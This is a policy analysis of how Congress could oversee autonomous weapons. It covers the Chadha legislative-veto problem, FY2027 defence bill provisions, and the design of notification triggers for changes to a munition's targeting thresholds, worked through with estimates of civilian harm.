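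If a court struck down the objection clause, the effect on oversight would depend on whether the Secretary kept the power to exempt weapons. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the legislative veto and left the executive's power in place. If judges did the same here, the Secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon by sending a notice and waiting 30 days. They might instead decide that Congress would not have allowed the exemption without the veto, and strike down the whole paragraph. Senators who want that stricter result could write into the bill that the exemption power ends if the objection clause is struck down.

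A court might never rule on the clause, because it is hard to think of anyone who could sue by showing that it injured them. Congress has kept writing committee vetoes into law since *Chadha* in 1983. Louis Fisher, a specialist on the separation of powers, counted more than 400 by 2005. Departments often respect them anyway, because the same committees decide next year's budget. But a Secretary who had already ignored the deadlines for execute orders could cite *Chadha* and ignore a committee's objection too.

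Congress has lawful ways to get a similar result. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* groups laws that reserve a right of review according to the action they require, and one such action is a joint resolution that goes to the President for signature. A law could block the exemption until Congress passed a resolution approving it. That would satisfy *Chadha*, but every new use of a weapon would need a majority in both houses and the President's agreement. A resolution of disapproval is much weaker, because the President could veto it and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. The simplest choice is to require notice and a waiting period without giving Congress the power to object. The committees could use the 30 days to call witnesses or start drafting a funding ban.

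### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the 2027 defence act, with the agreement of its Republican majority. The relevant section of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has the same title as its counterpart in the Coons-Reed bill, and the Arms Control Association described the language as largely unchanged. The 30-day objection therefore probably survived, but the committee could have changed a single clause without changing the title.

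The committee also added provisions requiring autonomous weapons to keep their target-selection data and logic, and the department to set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly's slightly earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), contains a similar provision on target-selection records and would also preserve the operator's actions for review after an attack.

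Near misses could be the most valuable records in the repository. If operators call off ten attacks on civilian trucks for every one that goes ahead, the repository would reveal a bad threshold long before casualty reports did. But the munition's software is expected to accept 1% of civilian trucks as targets, so when it attacked one, an official could say that it had worked as designed and record no failure. Congress would also learn nothing from a repository inside the department unless a law or a committee required the department to share it.

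Section 1048 of the committee's bill would require a yearly report to the committees on the rules of engagement. The report would include a copy of any revised standing rules, with the legal and policy reasons for each change; a description of the extra rules that regional commanders had issued; and a list of the forces that American troops could attack without first seeing a hostile act. The Secretary and the department's senior lawyers would have to certify that all the rules complied with the law of armed conflict.

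For encoded settings, the report would come too late and not reach far enough down the chain of command. It would be due by 15 March and cover the previous calendar year, so the committees might not learn of a change made in early January until more than 14 months later. They would get the text of the standing rules but only descriptions of the regional ones, and nothing on choices made by lower units. Adding "and any numerical value that puts these rules into effect in a weapon's software" would fix the second problem.

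According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's bill would instead make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". The directive could then cover software that suggests targets to people, such as the system American forces used in the Iran campaign. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in the same magazine, reports that the House bill would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Because both committees want some form of incident reporting, it is more likely than most of these provisions to reach a final text.

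The annual defense bill may not have a final text. Both committees approved their versions in June, by 44 to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate. On 30 June the House rejected the rule for debating its bill by 198 to 224, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The rule would have allowed votes on 312 amendments and attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. The House made that defeat final on 13 July, the Congressional Research Service noted in an update. The defense bill was still stuck in the Senate in late October and does not appear to have become law by early December.

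Since the 1970s, Congress has enacted the defence act an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November, and several recent acts became law in late December. But this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so a new Congress would have to reintroduce the notification duties.

### Thirty versions later

Patel's objection that notification duties suit separate, identifiable actions is strongest when settings change quickly. If a unit loads r new files a day and notice is due after D days, the number of later files already loaded when the notice arrives is

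N = r × D

If the file changes once a day and the deadline for notifying legislators is 30 days, they may not learn of a change until 30 more have followed. If a crew revises the file six times every morning, 180 more may have followed.

The harm depends on how many attacks take place in the meantime. Suppose the munitions make ten attacks a day in the area described earlier, which has 200 military vehicles and 800 civilian trucks. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the share of civilian trucks among the vehicles accepted as targets from about 4% to about 11%.

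| Deadline | Attacks before notice | Civilian trucks hit at 0.95 | Civilian trucks hit at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 20 | about 1 | about 2 |
| 30 days | 300 | about 13 | about 34 |

A 30-day deadline would therefore allow about 21 additional attacks on civilian trucks before any committee heard of the lower threshold. The commander could also restore the threshold to 0.95 on day 29. The notice would then describe a problem that no longer existed, and a busy committee would probably take no action.

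A 48-hour deadline is better, but it gives officials less time to test the new file, so a notice might state the new number without its effects. Staff would also have to read notices at weekends. Existing law sets such a deadline for single operations despite these drawbacks, but those operations are far less frequent than file changes. For settings, what triggers a notice matters more than the deadline, because it determines how many notices staff must read.

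### Choosing the trigger

The simplest trigger for a notice is any change. This leaves the department no room to argue about what is significant, and software could send the notices automatically. But if 40 units each loaded one new file a day, the committees would get 14,600 notices a year. At five minutes each, reading them would take one aide about 30 working weeks. Nearly all would report a new time window or a shifted boundary, so a department could comply in full and still hide a bad change among the routine ones.

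The committees could use a program to pick out the notices that matter. That would work well for numbers, and the committees, rather than the department, would decide what counted as important. But they would then hold a nearly complete record of where and when the munitions had flown, which is among the most sensitive information about them. Officials would have a good argument for keeping the database out of Congress.

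A second option is to require notice only when a setting crosses a limit, which would keep notices few and meaningful. Congress might accept any threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 and any harm ceiling up to 1, and require notice of values outside those ranges.

Officials could evade such limits, though, sometimes in ways that would look like ordinary management. A programme office could ask for a range of 0.70 to 0.99 at the start and never have to notify anyone. If the law covered changes of "more than 0.05" from the previous file, a commander could go from 0.95 to 0.80 in three steps of exactly 0.05. Lawmakers can prevent this by measuring each change from the last value they were told about. They would find it harder to deal with settings that are each within their limits but risky in combination.

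The most serious gap is that a setting's effect can change while its value stays the same. If the contractor retrains the classifier, the new version might accept 3% of civilian trucks as targets at a threshold of 0.95, where the old one accepted 1%. The configuration file would be identical, so the change could not be detected by limiting the file's values.

The third kind of trigger avoids this by measuring what the weapon does. A law could require notice whenever more than four of a weapon's last 50 attacks had hit the wrong object. In the same area as before, the rule would require notice by chance alone about 6% of the time at the old threshold of 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would raise that to about 67%, so the rule would miss about a third of such changes over the first 50 attacks.

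Those figures assume that investigators identify every mistake. If they recognised only half of the wrongly attacked trucks, the chance of an alarm at 0.90 would fall to about 15%. A department that looked less carefully for civilian casualties would send fewer notices, and the reported cuts to Central Command's casualty team make this a realistic concern. The trigger also works only after people have died.

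Testing can provide the measurement earlier. Before a unit used a new file or classifier, software could run it through a fixed library of scenes, count the civilian trucks it accepted, and compare that number with the count for the last version Congress knew about. In the earlier trial with 1,000 civilian trucks, the count rose from 10 to 30 when the threshold fell to 0.90. A rule requiring notice whenever the count doubled would have applied before launch. It would also cover a retrained classifier, but not a new time window. However, a fixed library could only partly match the area where the munition would fly.

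No single trigger seems good enough, but a test and a limit cover most of each other's gaps. For the munition, a workable law might contain these duties:

| Event | Notice to the defence committees |
|---|---|
| First use of the weapon | The permitted range for each setting, with test results, 30 days in advance |
| A value outside its range | Before the unit loads the file, or within 48 hours in an emergency |
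| Twice as many civilian objects accepted in tests | Before use, or within 48 hours in an emergency |
| All other changes | A monthly count, with a fingerprint of each file |

The monthly row would let a committee ask for a particular file later without receiving thousands of target areas. The emergency rule could still make the other rules ineffective. Section 119a has a similar exception for urgent new programs, and a department at war can call almost anything urgent. The law should at least require a named general to sign each emergency notice.

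The boat-strike dispute suggests making the penalty automatic. The law could bar the department from spending anything on attacks with settings outside the range until it had sent the notice, instead of taking away travel money after a notice fails to arrive. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because the ban would depend on whether the department had sent the notice, not on a committee's vote. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend can also face criminal charges under the Antideficiency Act, although apparently nobody has ever been charged. An officer asked to load a threshold of 0.80 would then have a personal reason to check that the department had sent the notice.
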